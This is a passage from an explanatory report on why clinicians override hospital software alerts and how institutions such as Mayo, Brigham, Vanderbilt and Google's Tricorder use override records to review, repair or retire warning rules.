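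But the hospital had changed its masking policy. Mayo Clinic announced that from April 10, patients and staff would no longer have to wear masks in most patient care areas, though they would still need them in high-risk settings. Al Wahsh and colleagues link the spike to this change. Their evidence is mainly the timing, since they don't trace individual mismatches between infections and precautions to the new policy.

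Masking can't be the whole explanation, because the policy covered most of Mayo's sites but a single site produced most of the overrides. That site had more complicated patients and infection protocols than the rest of Mayo, so the alert appeared more often there. Its bedside nurses saw checking isolation rules as the infection-control team's job, and many were new to the role after high staff turnover.

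In the notation used earlier, neither *θ* nor *s* had changed, but the inputs *x* had, because the same rule was now checking patients under a different masking policy. Overrides can therefore rise, and a rule that worked tolerably for years can become a nuisance, without anyone changing the system. The override rate would have been a poor warning sign here, because the three rising alerts averaged 95.3%, almost the same as the eight steady ones. The number of firings revealed the problem.

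Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators, as a silent entry on their list. They later say the improvements were implemented but give no figures from afterwards, so it is unclear whether overrides fell or patients' isolation precautions improved.

### Why the rules survive review at Brigham

Brigham reviews alerts that people ignore but removes few of them, so it is a useful place to ask why. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people there between September 2023 and March 2024. Fifteen were clinicians who receive the alerts. The other seven helped run them as members of the committees that approve alerts, clinical leads who help design them or, in one case, a member of the information systems team.

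Every month the information systems team reviews alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less, and discusses whether to change or retire them. It takes some back to the committee that approved them, which is often reluctant to retire them. As a result, the hospital retires at most two of its thousands of alerts a month.

Many alerts stay in place because they don't meet the threshold for review. Staff at Mayo acted on the medication alert, the most heavily overridden of the steady eight, in 1.2% of firings. Even that alert would not be reviewed if Brigham applied its usual threshold strictly. The information systems employee told Khan and Schnipper that an alert whose advice people take "even 20% of the time", which means they override it 80% of the time, is "a really good" one.

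Clinicians and administrators at Brigham also judge alerts differently. Clinicians wanted alerts that changed how they treated patients. According to the interviewees, the hospital's administration considers an alert successful if it fires under the conditions it was programmed for and gives accurate information. An alert that everyone dismisses can meet this standard. Because overrides don't count as evidence of failure under it, collecting more of them wouldn't help to get the alert removed.

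Several interviewees said that patient-safety leaders worry much more about a missed case than about a useless interruption. One committee member described the prevailing view as "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another said that colleagues favoured aggressive alerts because they didn't trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted, and found this "very frustrating". Incentives probably favour keeping alerts too. If a patient comes to harm after a hospital removes an alert, people can identify the alert and the committee that removed it. Nobody has to answer for keeping an alert that occasionally takes a few seconds from each of hundreds of people.

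Interviewees said the hospital tends to respond to a safety incident or a new regulatory requirement by adding an alert, because an alert is cheaper than changing how people work. Their example was checking a patient's home medications, the task that also produced Mayo's most overridden alert. Hiring and training pharmacy technicians might make the medication lists more accurate, but an alert telling doctors to complete them costs far less. The alert then has to stay for as long as the underlying problem remains, even if doctors keep dismissing it.

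Even an alert that everyone agrees is faulty may take months to change. The information systems employee described comparing the alerts on contrast dye, which patients receive before some scans, with a new hospital policy. This meant finding the right person, waiting for a monthly committee, and then perhaps hearing that a different committee should decide. The employee admitted that the team had "probably slacked a bit" in reviewing alerts after launch because it lacked time. New alerts get closer attention, and the hospital often runs them silently for a few weeks before launch to see how often they would fire.

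The people who override the alerts have little say in changing them. One clinical lead knew of no way for users to report problems apart from the comment box, where most comments are "very angry". Users don't normally take part in the monthly review.

This account rests on only 22 people. Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians through mailing lists and got four positive replies. They found another eleven clinicians through colleagues who suggested people who might be interested, and only one of the fifteen was a senior hospital doctor. People with strong feelings about alerts were probably more likely to agree to take part. The explanations for why rules survive come from the other seven people, and some are second-hand, such as the committee members' descriptions of what patient-safety leaders fear. All 22 worked at one hospital, whose parent system, Mass General Brigham, has used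 override comments to repair some of its rules.

Research elsewhere supports some of the findings. Al Wahsh and colleagues also found that alerts at Mayo often had no clear owner after launch. In Alabama, Masud and colleagues point to hospitals' fear of legal liability for disabling an alert, even one that has proved ineffective.

### Allergy alerts for drugs that patients have tolerated

An allergy alert can also persist simply because nobody has updated the patient's record. Suppose a patient mentions that morphine once made them itch, and a nurse adds morphine to the allergy list. Itching is a common side effect of opioids and usually isn't a true allergy. Years later a doctor orders morphine and overrides the alert, and the patient takes the drug without trouble. The software adds that dose to the medication record but leaves the allergy list unchanged, so the next morphine order triggers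 the same alert.

Two of the clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed described versions of this. One complained about opioid "allergies" entered long ago because of itching. The other described alerts for acetaminophen (paracetamol) in patients who had taken it six times during their latest hospital stay.

The Alabama hospital's records suggest that the problem is widespread. About half of the allergy alerts concerned drugs the patient had received since the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues also found that in 56% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug before and received it again after 2023. The 9,111 patients involved averaged 11 alerts each during the year. Yet prescribers rarely used an override to report that the allergy list needed correcting, choosing the reason "Allergy information not correct" for only 469 overrides, less than half of one percent.

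Masud and colleagues assumed, but did not confirm, that patients had tolerated these earlier doses. A reaction may be delayed, mild or missing from the record, and some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in people who have taken them safely before. Their figures are best read as an estimate of how many alerts are worth reviewing.

Even after a formal test rules out an allergy, it often stays on the patient's record. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (Molloy, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reviews programmes that give patients a supervised dose to find out whether they are allergic. In one study, 28% of patients who passed the test for penicillin still had the allergy on their record. Removing it is a separate step, and people forget. Another team added an alert to remind clinicians 24 hours after the test, which raised the share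 of updated records from 51% to 67%. Corrected entries can also come back, such as when the software imports an old allergy list from another hospital. Studies found that clinicians wrongly restored the allergy for about 7% of patients.

The software could check the medication record before showing an alert. But according to Masud and colleagues, widely used commercial systems let hospitals filter allergy alerts only by the type and severity of the reaction, which isn't enough to show that a patient tolerates a drug. Another option is to let the software correct the allergy list. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, calls permission to do so "as much a governance question as a technical one". Correcting the list would not change the alert rule.

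### The case for keeping a rule that most people override

A randomised trial of Brigham's kidney-disease alert is the best evidence that an alert can help patients even when doctors usually override it. Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, divided 174 primary care clinicians into two groups. One group saw the alert, which recommended a drug or a higher dose for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. For the other group, the software ran the same rule without showing the alert, to identify comparable patients.

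Clinicians who saw the alert overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. But 49.9% of their patients received a recommended treatment or test, compared with 34.6% in the other group. Some clinicians evidently dismissed the alert and then ordered the treatment as they usually would. After six months, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen by an average of 14.6 mm Hg in the alert group and 11.7 in the other.

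The benefit was modest. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many patients got their blood pressure under control. Clinicians in the alert group had also received an email asking them to pledge to follow the advice, which may explain part of the benefit. The alert also had a small drawback, since *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* identified four drug orders that doctors appear to have signed through the alert by mistake. Still, a committee that looked only at the override rate might have removed an alert that was lowering patients' blood pressure.

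Other alerts achieve much less. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) examines an alert that encouraged clinicians to stop drugs their patients might no longer need. Clinicians acted on it in an estimated 0.7% of encounters, and the trial found no benefit.

Whether a heavily overridden rule is worth keeping depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it causes. In an invented example, a rule fires 10,000 times a year and staff override it 98% of the time, so they follow it 200 times. If one in 50 of those times prevents a serious injury, the rule prevents four serious injuries a year. Khan and Schnipper cite an estimate that alerts at one large health system took up about 71 hours a month for 53,106 firings, or roughly five seconds each. At that rate, staff would spend about 14 hours a year on the invented rule, which is little time for preventing four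 serious injuries.

But interruptions may also cause injuries, if they lead people to miss other warnings. Let *N* be the number of firings, *a* the share that staff follow, *p* the chance that following one prevents a serious injury, and *q* the chance that a firing contributes to a serious injury elsewhere. The net number of injuries prevented is

*N*(*ap* − *q*).

In the example, *ap* is 0.02 × 0.02, or 4 in 10,000. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the rule prevents four injuries for each one it causes, and the hospital should keep it. If *q* is 5 in 10,000, the override rate is still 98%, but the hospital should remove the rule because it causes five injuries for every four it prevents.

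An override log gives *N* and a rough value for *a*, but estimating *p* and *q* requires data on patients' outcomes, which hospitals rarely measure for individual alerts. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reports that the odds of a clinician acting roughly halved with each additional alert in an encounter. This hints that *q* isn't zero, although busy or complicated visits could also produce that pattern.

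A hospital can often improve the balance by narrowing when a rule fires instead of deleting it. Suppose half of the invented rule's firings reach doctors before they can act on them, as the panel thought happened with Mayo's medication alert. Removing those 5,000 firings would halve the distraction, and the rule would still prevent all four injuries.

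## Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt: using override records to repair the rules

Brigham and Women's Hospital rarely retires an alert, but its parent group, Mass General Brigham, repairs faulty ones, as does Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Nashville. Staff at both read the comments users type when they override an alert. If a comment reveals a fault, they work out what went wrong and edit the rule. Researchers at both have published enough detail to trace a few complaints to the resulting edits.

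### Angry comments and faulty rules

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham) was reading override records and happened to notice that some comments were unusually angry. Colleagues investigated a sample of the alerts that drew such comments and found that some were broken. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) then tested whether comments could reveal faulty rules systematically.

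Between May 2015 and March 2017, users saw alerts from 282 rules, and 120 of those rules drew ten or more comments. For each of these, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. For example, one doctor had written "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", and the reviewer could check whether the patient's potassium (K) was 4.3. The reviewer classed a rule as broken if it had fired even once against its own stated logic, and as improvable if it had failed to account for something important in a chart. A second reviewer checked the classifications.

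By this standard, 62 rules were broken and 13 were improvable. Together they made up 26.6% of the active rules, a share Aaron and colleagues called unacceptable from a safety perspective. The true share may be higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But one bad firing was enough to fail a rule, so some of the 75 may have worked properly most of the time.

The potassium comment led staff to fix an alert for digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. When a laboratory couldn't measure a blood sample, it entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, and the alert fired even though the patient's potassium had not been low. Staff changed the rule to require a number, and firings fell from 977 to 474 a week.

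Another alert told doctors to check the blood level of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients who were only using it as eye drops. Staff excluded the eye drops, but firings did not fall significantly, so a correct repair evidently doesn't always make an alert fire much less often. In a third case, doctors complained that an alert recommended a beta blocker for heart patients already taking one called carvedilol. The rule had missed carvedilol because the drug database classed it as an "alpha/beta blocker". Staff had already corrected this by the time the researchers investigated, so the study can't show that the comments prompted the correction.

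How often a rule drew comments was a poor guide to whether it was faulty. Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 rules by the share of firings that drew a comment, and only 8 of the top 20 had a malfunction. A random 20 would have included about 12. They then ranked the rules by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested frustration, and 16 of the top 20 were faulty. A classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17 but took much more work. Since comments averaged only 25 characters, the group decided that staff could read all of them every day, with the frustrated ones highlighted.

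### Reading the comments every day

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes the daily review of override comments at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt from January 1, 2019 to June 1, 2022. In that time the two organisations' alerts fired about 47 million times, and users left 623,270 override comments. Each night a program extracts the previous day's comments and emails them to a team of analysts and clinicians, who read them on working days. They open patients' charts when necessary and contact the commenter if a comment is unclear.

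At Mass General Brigham, reading the comments takes the team an average of an hour per working day, plus half an hour for cases that need closer clinical review. The team received roughly 440 comments per working day of the study, which leaves about eight seconds to read each one. That is enough time to notice "already received beta blocker", but the team could easily miss a subtler objection.

Users can also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on the alert and type a comment, which reaches the team immediately. VUMC's *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020) reported that Epic, the company that makes the record software, was adding the idea to its product. Only 2,639 comments arrived this way, but Rubins and colleagues found them more likely to point to a needed change. They don't investigate a face without a comment because a frown alone, like an override without a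 comment, doesn't tell them what to fix.

Many comments are not complaints. In a sample of 200, 22% gave a clinical reason for making an exception, and another 10% accepted the advice or supplied information the alert had asked for. About 19% were complaints that the alert had fired wrongly, and 14% that it had gone to the wrong person. Half of the sample came from the faces, but override comments outnumber comments from the faces by more than 200 to one, so complaints are probably rarer in the nightly email than in the sample.

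Some users misunderstood the comment box. A few typed their passwords into it, and the software now tries to remove these before sending the email. Others responded to a warning about a patient's metal implant by writing that the implant was safe for an MRI scan, presumably expecting the scanner staff to see it. Those comments go to the alert team a day later, not to radiology.

### Four repairs

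Rubins and colleagues describe four repairs but don't say which organisation made each one. The fastest was to an alert meant to warn anaesthetists when a patient due for anaesthesia was taking a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, a type of drug that can interact dangerously with those used in anaesthesia. Someone who needed a screenshot temporarily set the alert to fire for every patient over 18, and this version went into live use by mistake. Negative feedback through the faces began within minutes of clinics opening. Staff corrected the rule within four hours, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in about 1.5 encounters a day.

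A single override comment led staff to repair an alert for heart surgery. The alert warned anaesthetists that a patient having a coronary bypass had not received a beta blocker in the previous 24 hours, but one user wrote that the patient had received one. The chart showed two doses of carvedilol, which was missing from the rule's list of beta blockers. Staff added it, and firings fell by 97%. The fault in the Partners heart alert had also been caused by carvedilol, which Rubins and colleagues call a frequent problem in such lists. Correcting one rule doesn't necessarily correct others with the same mistake.

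The sepsis case is less clear. One organisation introduced eight sepsis alerts, and users constantly objected that their patients did not have sepsis and that they couldn't see why the alerts had fired. Staff decided the main problem was a lack of explanation, so they rewrote the text to show the risk factors, vital signs and test results behind each alert. The alerts still fired as often as before. Clinicians reportedly found the new text an improvement, although Rubins and colleagues give no figures for acceptance or patients' health.

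In the notation used earlier, the display settings in *s* changed, but the same patient would still trigger the same alert. If users were right that many of these patients didn't have sepsis, a better explanation would help them dismiss false alarms faster but wouldn't prevent them. One clinician at Brigham later told Khan and Schnipper that they often disagreed with "the sepsis flag" and didn't think it had ever helped them catch a new case, though this may have been a different alert.

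The last repair began when a user at a small community hospital reported that an alert about missing "primary teams" was unhelpful. Staff contacted the user and learned that the hospital was too small to assign patients to primary teams, so the alert was firing for everyone. After the hospital's leaders agreed, staff switched the alert off there and left it on elsewhere.

The heart-surgery repair is strong evidence that an override can change a rule. A user named the fault in an override comment, staff confirmed it in the chart, and correcting it nearly stopped the alert. It is the only one of the four repairs that Rubins and colleagues trace explicitly to an override comment. The anaesthesia complaints came through the faces, and for the other two cases they mention only "feedback". They present all four as illustrations and do not count the repairs, so readers cannot calculate how many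 of the 623,270 comments led to one.

Three of the four alerts were also fairly easy to agree about, since each was clearly failing to do what it was meant to do. A comment that an alert is accurate but not worth the interruption is harder to act on, and disagreements of that kind are among the reasons some rules stay in place after review at Brigham. The study also didn't cover drug-interaction warnings, because the organisations had not yet set up a similar way to collect feedback on them, so a doctor's comment on the tramadol warning would not have reached the team this way.

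### Clickbusters: reviewing alerts one at a time

The nightly email depends on users taking the trouble to write. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes a more systematic effort at Vanderbilt called Clickbusters, in which volunteers examined alerts one at a time. When it began in 2020, Vanderbilt had 419 alerts of this type, which fired 488,425 times a week. Only 42,982 of those firings interrupted users. Users accepted 1.5% of all firings and 9.1% of the ones that interrupted them.

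The volunteers were mostly clinicians with training in editing the record software. For each alert they followed ten steps:

1. Review the alert's current logic and appearance.
2. Look at how often it fires and how often people accept it, by department and type of user.
3. Search the project records for the reasons behind its design and earlier changes.
4. Consider it from the user's side, by reading override comments or writing to the people who receive it most.
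5. Check the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether to keep the alert, and list possible improvements.
7. Discuss these with clinical and technical leaders.
8. Make the changes in a separate development version.
9. Test the alert and release it.
10. Monitor the results and share them.

Overrides also helped determine which alerts got attention. Each alert, or group of related alerts, had a burden score equal to its total firings plus ten times its interruptive overrides. The flu-vaccination alerts had 39,740 firings and 6,681 interruptive overrides, for a score of 106,550. Volunteers earned more points for working on alerts with higher scores, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards. A high score marked an alert as worth investigating, but volunteers still had to work out what, if anything, was wrong with it.

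One prize went to whoever eliminated the most clicks, which might have tempted people to switch off useful alerts. But changes had to go through the hospital's usual approval process, and the volunteers switched off 10 of the 84 alerts they reviewed. They modified 42 and concluded that the other 32 needed no change.

After two rounds of about three months each, alerts fired 71,227 fewer times a week, a drop of about 15%. This figure covers all firings, including those that users could ignore without clicking. VUMC's news report mistakenly described them as interruptive alerts, since the hospital had only 42,982 interruptive firings a week to begin with. McCoy and colleagues adjusted the figure for changes in alerts that nobody had edited, a sensible precaution because the programme coincided with the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

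More than half of the reduction, 40,813 weekly firings, came from a single alert about managing chronic illness that had been firing unnecessarily. A participating primary care doctor, who was not certified to edit the software, proposed switching it off. Without that alert, the total cut would have been roughly 6%. A hospital that repeats the programme may get a much smaller reduction unless it also has an unnecessary alert that fires very often and that nobody has questioned.

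McCoy and colleagues measured alert firings and clicks but not patient outcomes. Their tenth step recommends monitoring related measures of care quality, yet the paper reports none. Staff saw fewer alerts, but it is unknown whether patients were safer or whether staff paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

### Searching the log for exclusions

A volunteer reviewing an alert can think of only so many exceptions, and may miss those involving patients in an unfamiliar part of the hospital. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tried to find such exceptions automatically in Vanderbilt's alert records.

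The researchers started with 2,991,823 firings of 139 alerts in 2019 and 2020. For each firing, they recorded whether the user accepted the alert, along with 2,689 details available before the alert appeared, such as the patient's age, diagnoses and test results and the user's department. Users accepted 12.3% of the alerts. The researchers left out alerts that users had accepted ten times or fewer, so the study could not examine alerts with almost no acceptances.

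The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict acceptance from these details. Its *AUC* was 0.919, which means that it scores a randomly chosen accepted firing higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 92% of the time. The model correctly predicted only 44% of acceptances, but this mattered less because the researchers mainly wanted to find situations in which users almost never accept an alert.

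Three further techniques extracted readable rules about these situations. One rule was that users are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert if the patient is in hospice care, and the corresponding suggestion was to stop showing the alert for those patients. The process generated so many suggestions that Liu and colleagues needed a way to discard those with weak support.

One of their tests estimates how likely it is that the true acceptance rate is very low. In their example, the screening alert fires 1,000 times for hospice patients and users accept it 16 times, or 1.6%. The calculation begins by treating every acceptance rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). Each acceptance adds 1 to the first number and each rejection adds 1 to the second:

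Beta(1 + 16, 1 + 984) = Beta(17, 985).

This curve describes which acceptance rates are plausible after seeing the data. Its average is 17/1,002, or about 1.7%, and 78.2% of the area under it lies at or below 2%. So there is a 78.2% chance that users' true acceptance rate for these patients is 2% or less. The researchers required a probability above 50%, so the suggestion passes.

The number of firings matters as well as the acceptance rate. Suppose the alert had fired only 125 times for hospice patients and users had accepted it twice. The rate would still be 1.6%, but the curve would be Beta(3, 124), and the suggestion would fail for lack of evidence because the chance of a true rate of 2% or less would be only about 46%. The calculation concerns only what users do, so someone still has to make the medical judgement of whether breast cancer screening is pointless for a hospice patient.

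Each suggested exclusion also had to remove less than 40% of an alert's firings, and users had to have rejected more than 98% of the firings it would remove. In all, 1,727 suggestions met all the conditions and went on to evaluation.

The researchers first compared these suggestions with the log of past changes to Vanderbilt's alerts. Sixty-three fully matched an edit staff had already made, and 13 partly matched one. The researchers then showed other suggestions to clinicians, who endorsed 20 more. That made 96 "helpful" suggestions, affecting 18 alerts. If all 96 had been in force in 2019 and 2020, they would have prevented 278,807 alert firings, or 9.3% of the total.

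Two alerts account for 92% of those avoidable firings. One prompts staff to confirm that a patient has arrived in an assigned bed, and the other flags an incomplete review of a patient's home medications. The medication alert, which resembles Mayo's most heavily overridden one, fired 625,525 times. The suggestions would have removed 117,519 of those firings, but users would still have rejected about 98% of the rest.

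The other 1,631 suggestions were not necessarily bad, because a suggestion could describe an exclusion differently from staff and still have the same effect. For example, the model proposed excluding premature infants whose reason for visiting was "Return" from an alert about eye examinations. Staff had already excluded all outpatients, and only outpatients had "Return" visits. To find more such cases, Liu and colleagues checked whether the alerts still fired in the suggested situations between March and June 2023. For 702 suggestions, they did not. The hospital had retired the alert in 425 of these cases and had probably edited the rule in the other 277.

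### Why matching edits do not prove that overrides caused them

Vanderbilt's change log comes from a program that compares each alert daily with the previous day's version and records any differences. This is a good way to find out what changed and when, because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering to make a note. But the log doesn't record why somebody made a change, so it can't show how many of the 76 matches are cases where overrides led to the change.

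One alert warns against prescribing certain painkillers, including ibuprofen, during pregnancy. The model suggested not showing it on the postpartum ward, and staff had made that same edit on August 6, 2020. They may have noticed that doctors on the ward kept overriding the alert, which is quite plausible because the edit fell within the second round of Clickbusters. Or someone may have realised that patients on a postpartum ward are no longer pregnant. An inappropriate alert annoys doctors and also looks wrong to anyone who reads the rule, so overrides and edits can coincide without one causing the other.

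The matches are also weaker evidence of predictive ability than they first appear. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes the 76 as matching "later manual updates", but at least two of the edits were made in 2020, inside the period that supplied the data. Liu and colleagues ran the model on old records and compared the results with decisions people had already made, so the model did not prompt any of these edits.

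A match also doesn't show that an edit was right. A suggestion counted as helpful if it agreed with a past change, so if staff had mistakenly excluded a group of patients who needed an alert, a suggestion to do the same would have counted too. VUMC's article says the suggestions would have reduced pop-ups "while maintaining patient safety", but Liu and colleagues list the effect on patients as unknown.

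The project software that Vanderbilt's team uses to track work on alerts could help to establish the cause, because it can contain the reasons for a design or a change. If the entry for August 6 cited override figures from the postpartum ward, that would be much better evidence than the matching edit. A log of alert rules may also miss some changes, such as a drug added to a list that the rule uses, if the hospital stores that list separately. Partners monitored changes to such underlying codes as well as to the rules.

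The comparison does show that log searches could sometimes save time. Hospital staff had made about 62% of the helpful changes by 2021 and another 16% only after 2022. For example, they excluded documentation work from an alert about shared care plans on March 16, 2023. The model had derived the same suggestion from data that ended more than two years earlier. Epic's software includes a tool called Tune-up that proposes similar changes, but according to Liu and colleagues it analyzes only one factor at a time.

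### When a low acceptance rate points to the users

Clinicians and committees did not approve every suggestion with strong statistical support. Liu and colleagues give these examples:

| Alert | Suggested exclusion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a first dose of the blood thinner warfarin | Visits to monitor patients on blood thinners | Clinicians agreed, because almost none of these patients are new to warfarin |
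| Offering naloxone, an overdose antidote, to patients at risk from opioids | Prescription refills | A committee was divided and kept the alert, citing Tennessee law |
| Recording a child's weight | Staff based at one adult hospital | Clinicians rejected it and suggested checking whether staff needed training |
| Assessing a patient who has screened positive for suicidal thoughts | Staff from a behavioural health consultation department | Clinicians rejected it and suggested retraining |

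The last two suggestions, like the hospice example, were based on evidence that users in a particular place rarely accepted the alert. But the department a clinician has logged into doesn't affect whether a suicidal patient needs an assessment. The child-weight alert concerns a task that may matter just as much at an adult hospital, where nurses could be less used to it. If staff were neglecting these tasks, removing the alerts would have hidden the problem.

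Clinicians' explanations were tentative. Liu and colleagues did not check charts to see whether the behavioural health staff had assessed their patients without accepting the alert. Some doctors had done this with Brigham's kidney-disease alert. The low acceptance rate may have reflected competent work that the log didn't capture. If so, retraining would not help. But removing the alert on that assumption, without checking, would be dangerous.

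An earlier model from some of the same researchers could have skipped this stage. It predicted how users would respond to drug alerts, so that the software could hide the ones they would probably reject. On past data, it could have hidden 294,871 alerts (54.1%), including only 430 that users had accepted, or about one in 686.

The researchers' measure counted only those 430 hidden alerts as mistakes. Hiding a correct alert counted as a success if a doctor had wrongly overridden it. In the outpatient study described earlier, reviewers faulted 88% of the overrides of kidney-related alerts, so a model that predicted those overrides perfectly would have hidden mostly alerts that the reviewers thought doctors should have followed. Liu and colleagues moved to readable rules partly because the earlier model lacked transparency. A clinician can reject a written suggestion about suicide-risk alerts,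 but might never learn that a model had stopped showing those alerts to certain staff.

Suppressing alerts also makes it harder to discover which ones were hidden by mistake, because nobody can accept an alert that doesn't appear. A hospital could address this by still showing a random sample of the alerts the model would hide.

At least one health system has tried suppression with real patients. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020) describes a model that hid shingles vaccination reminders when clinicians seemed unlikely to act on them. During a six-week pilot, reminders fell by 42.2%, while the number that clinicians responded to each day stayed stable. Vaccine reminders are a sensible place to start because a patient who misses one can usually get the vaccine later, but the pilot provides little evidence that hiding warnings of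 immediate danger would be safe. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, describes suppression based on prescribers' past responses as feasible in single-site studies.

### Using language models to read the comments

Vanderbilt's users wrote 85,886 override comments in the year to September 2023, an average of 239 per alert. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language model GPT-4 could summarise such comments. Using 3,919 comments on eight alerts, GPT-4 and two physicians wrote separate summaries of the reasons for overriding each alert. Five experts then rated the summaries without knowing their source.

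On a five-point scale, the experts rated GPT-4's summaries 3.4 for completeness on average, compared with 2.7 for the physicians'. Accuracy ratings were equal at 4.5, and usefulness ratings were close, at 4.0 and 3.9. The experts found no invented reasons. The researchers did not use the summaries to edit live alerts. A list of common reasons also omits the information in the patient's chart, which Rubins and colleagues needed to discover that carvedilol was missing.

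A language model that had no override records did less well. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the logic of seven alerts and asked for improvements. Experts rated its suggestions 2.7 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.5 for suggestions from people who had worked on the alerts during Clickbusters. One of ChatGPT's suggestions included "etanerfigut", which is not a real drug. The two studies used different models for different tasks, so we can't tell from them how much the comments helped. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

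More recent projects have focused on collecting better feedback. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts* describes a survey attached to seven alerts, which drew 72 responses between July and October 2024. The project then switched to a software supplier's feedback tool and added it to about 400 alerts. By March 28, 2025, the tool had received 1,956 responses. The most common rating was 1 out of 5, but 43% of the responses contained no rating, so the written comments remained important.

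*Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, addresses the lists of coded override reasons. These lists currently vary widely between hospitals, and common codes could make hospitals easier to compare. They would be less useful for finding an unexpected fault, since no standard list is likely to include "carvedilol is missing".

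Comments are useful only if people write something meaningful. At two Saudi hospitals, users entered text for fewer than one in 200 overridden alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

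## Google's code warnings: a written rule for what happens when users reject an alert

At Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, an alert gets repaired when somebody notices a complaint and chooses to pursue it. Google has a written rule for Tricorder, its system for showing programmers automated warnings. If users reject too many warnings from one checking program, its author has to improve it, or Google can switch it off.

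Tricorder works during *code review*, in which a colleague checks each change before it enters Google's shared codebase. Tricorder sends each submitted change to programs called *analyzers*, most of which look for problems without running the code. One looks for unused variables, for example, and another for likely bugs in Java. Their warnings appear within minutes as comments beside the relevant lines, so the programmer and the reviewer both see them. In 2015 only two or three people maintained Tricorder, and other teams had written most of the analyzers.

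### What a "Not useful" click does

Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, set out the procedure. A programmer who objects to a warning can click "Not useful". A reviewer who agrees with it can click "Please fix", which asks the author to deal with it. If the analyzer has proposed a correction, the author can insert it by clicking "Apply fix". A "Not useful" click starts the following process:

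1. A link appears that lets the user report a bug to the team responsible for the analyzer. The report already contains the details of the warning, and the user can add an explanation.
2. The click raises the analyzer's *not-useful rate*, which Google expects the analyzer's author to check on a dashboard.
3. If the rate reaches 10%, the analyzer goes on probation, and its author must show progress towards fixing the problem.
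4. If the rate goes above 25%, the Tricorder team may switch the analyzer off immediately.

The rate for each analyzer is

Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix).

Suppose an analyzer's warnings receive 12 "Not useful" clicks, 70 "Please fix" clicks and 18 "Apply fix" clicks. The "Not useful" rate is 12 out of 100 clicks, or 12%, so the analyzer goes on probation. Someone who reads a warning and does nothing has no effect on the rate.

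*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter version. Each click now filed a bug report automatically, whereas users had previously filed one after 10% to 60% of clicks, depending on the analyzer. The team also disabled any analyzer with a rejection rate above 10% until its author improved it. A later book chapter from Google describes a milder rule, under which the team disables analyzers whose authors don't work on the problem. The team seems to have used this power sparingly. By 2018 it had disabled analyzers several times, but rarely permanently.

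User complaints sometimes lead an analyzer's author to a bug. DocComments, which checks the documentation in Java code, started on probation while its author worked to get its "Not useful" rate below 10%. In week 24 of 2014, a new bug caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks. The author traced it using the click records and users' reports, but the fix wasn't released until week 33, so the rule doesn't guarantee a fast repair.

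In other cases the warning is correct and users have misunderstood it. One check covered a function that inserts values into text and accepts only the placeholder %s. Programmers kept using other placeholders that work in similar functions, and about once a week somebody reported that the warning was wrong. The warning was right every time. The team rewrote the message to state that only %s works, and the reports stopped. This is good evidence of learning from overrides, because the same code now produces a different message and the reason for the edit is on record.

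A programmer's click on a Tricorder alert doesn't alter the analyzer, but the analyzer's author receives the complaints and can edit the check for everyone. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes Tricorder as a system that "resets" after programmers respond, without learning from earlier runs, which is a fair description of the software but leaves out the author's role.

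### Owners, thresholds and consequences

Sadowski and colleagues call the arrangement a "contract" with the people who write analyzers. The team can also disable an analyzer if nobody fixes the bugs that users report. In the team's experience, pride in their work and the threat of removal make analyzer writers "highly motivated" to fix problems.

Hospitals often lack some part of this arrangement. Many of Mayo's alerts had no clear owner, and crossing Brigham's review threshold leads only to a discussion. At Google, an author who ignores a high rejection rate risks having the analyzer disabled. People who want to keep an unpopular warning at Google therefore have to improve it, whereas at Brigham the work falls mainly on those who want to remove one.

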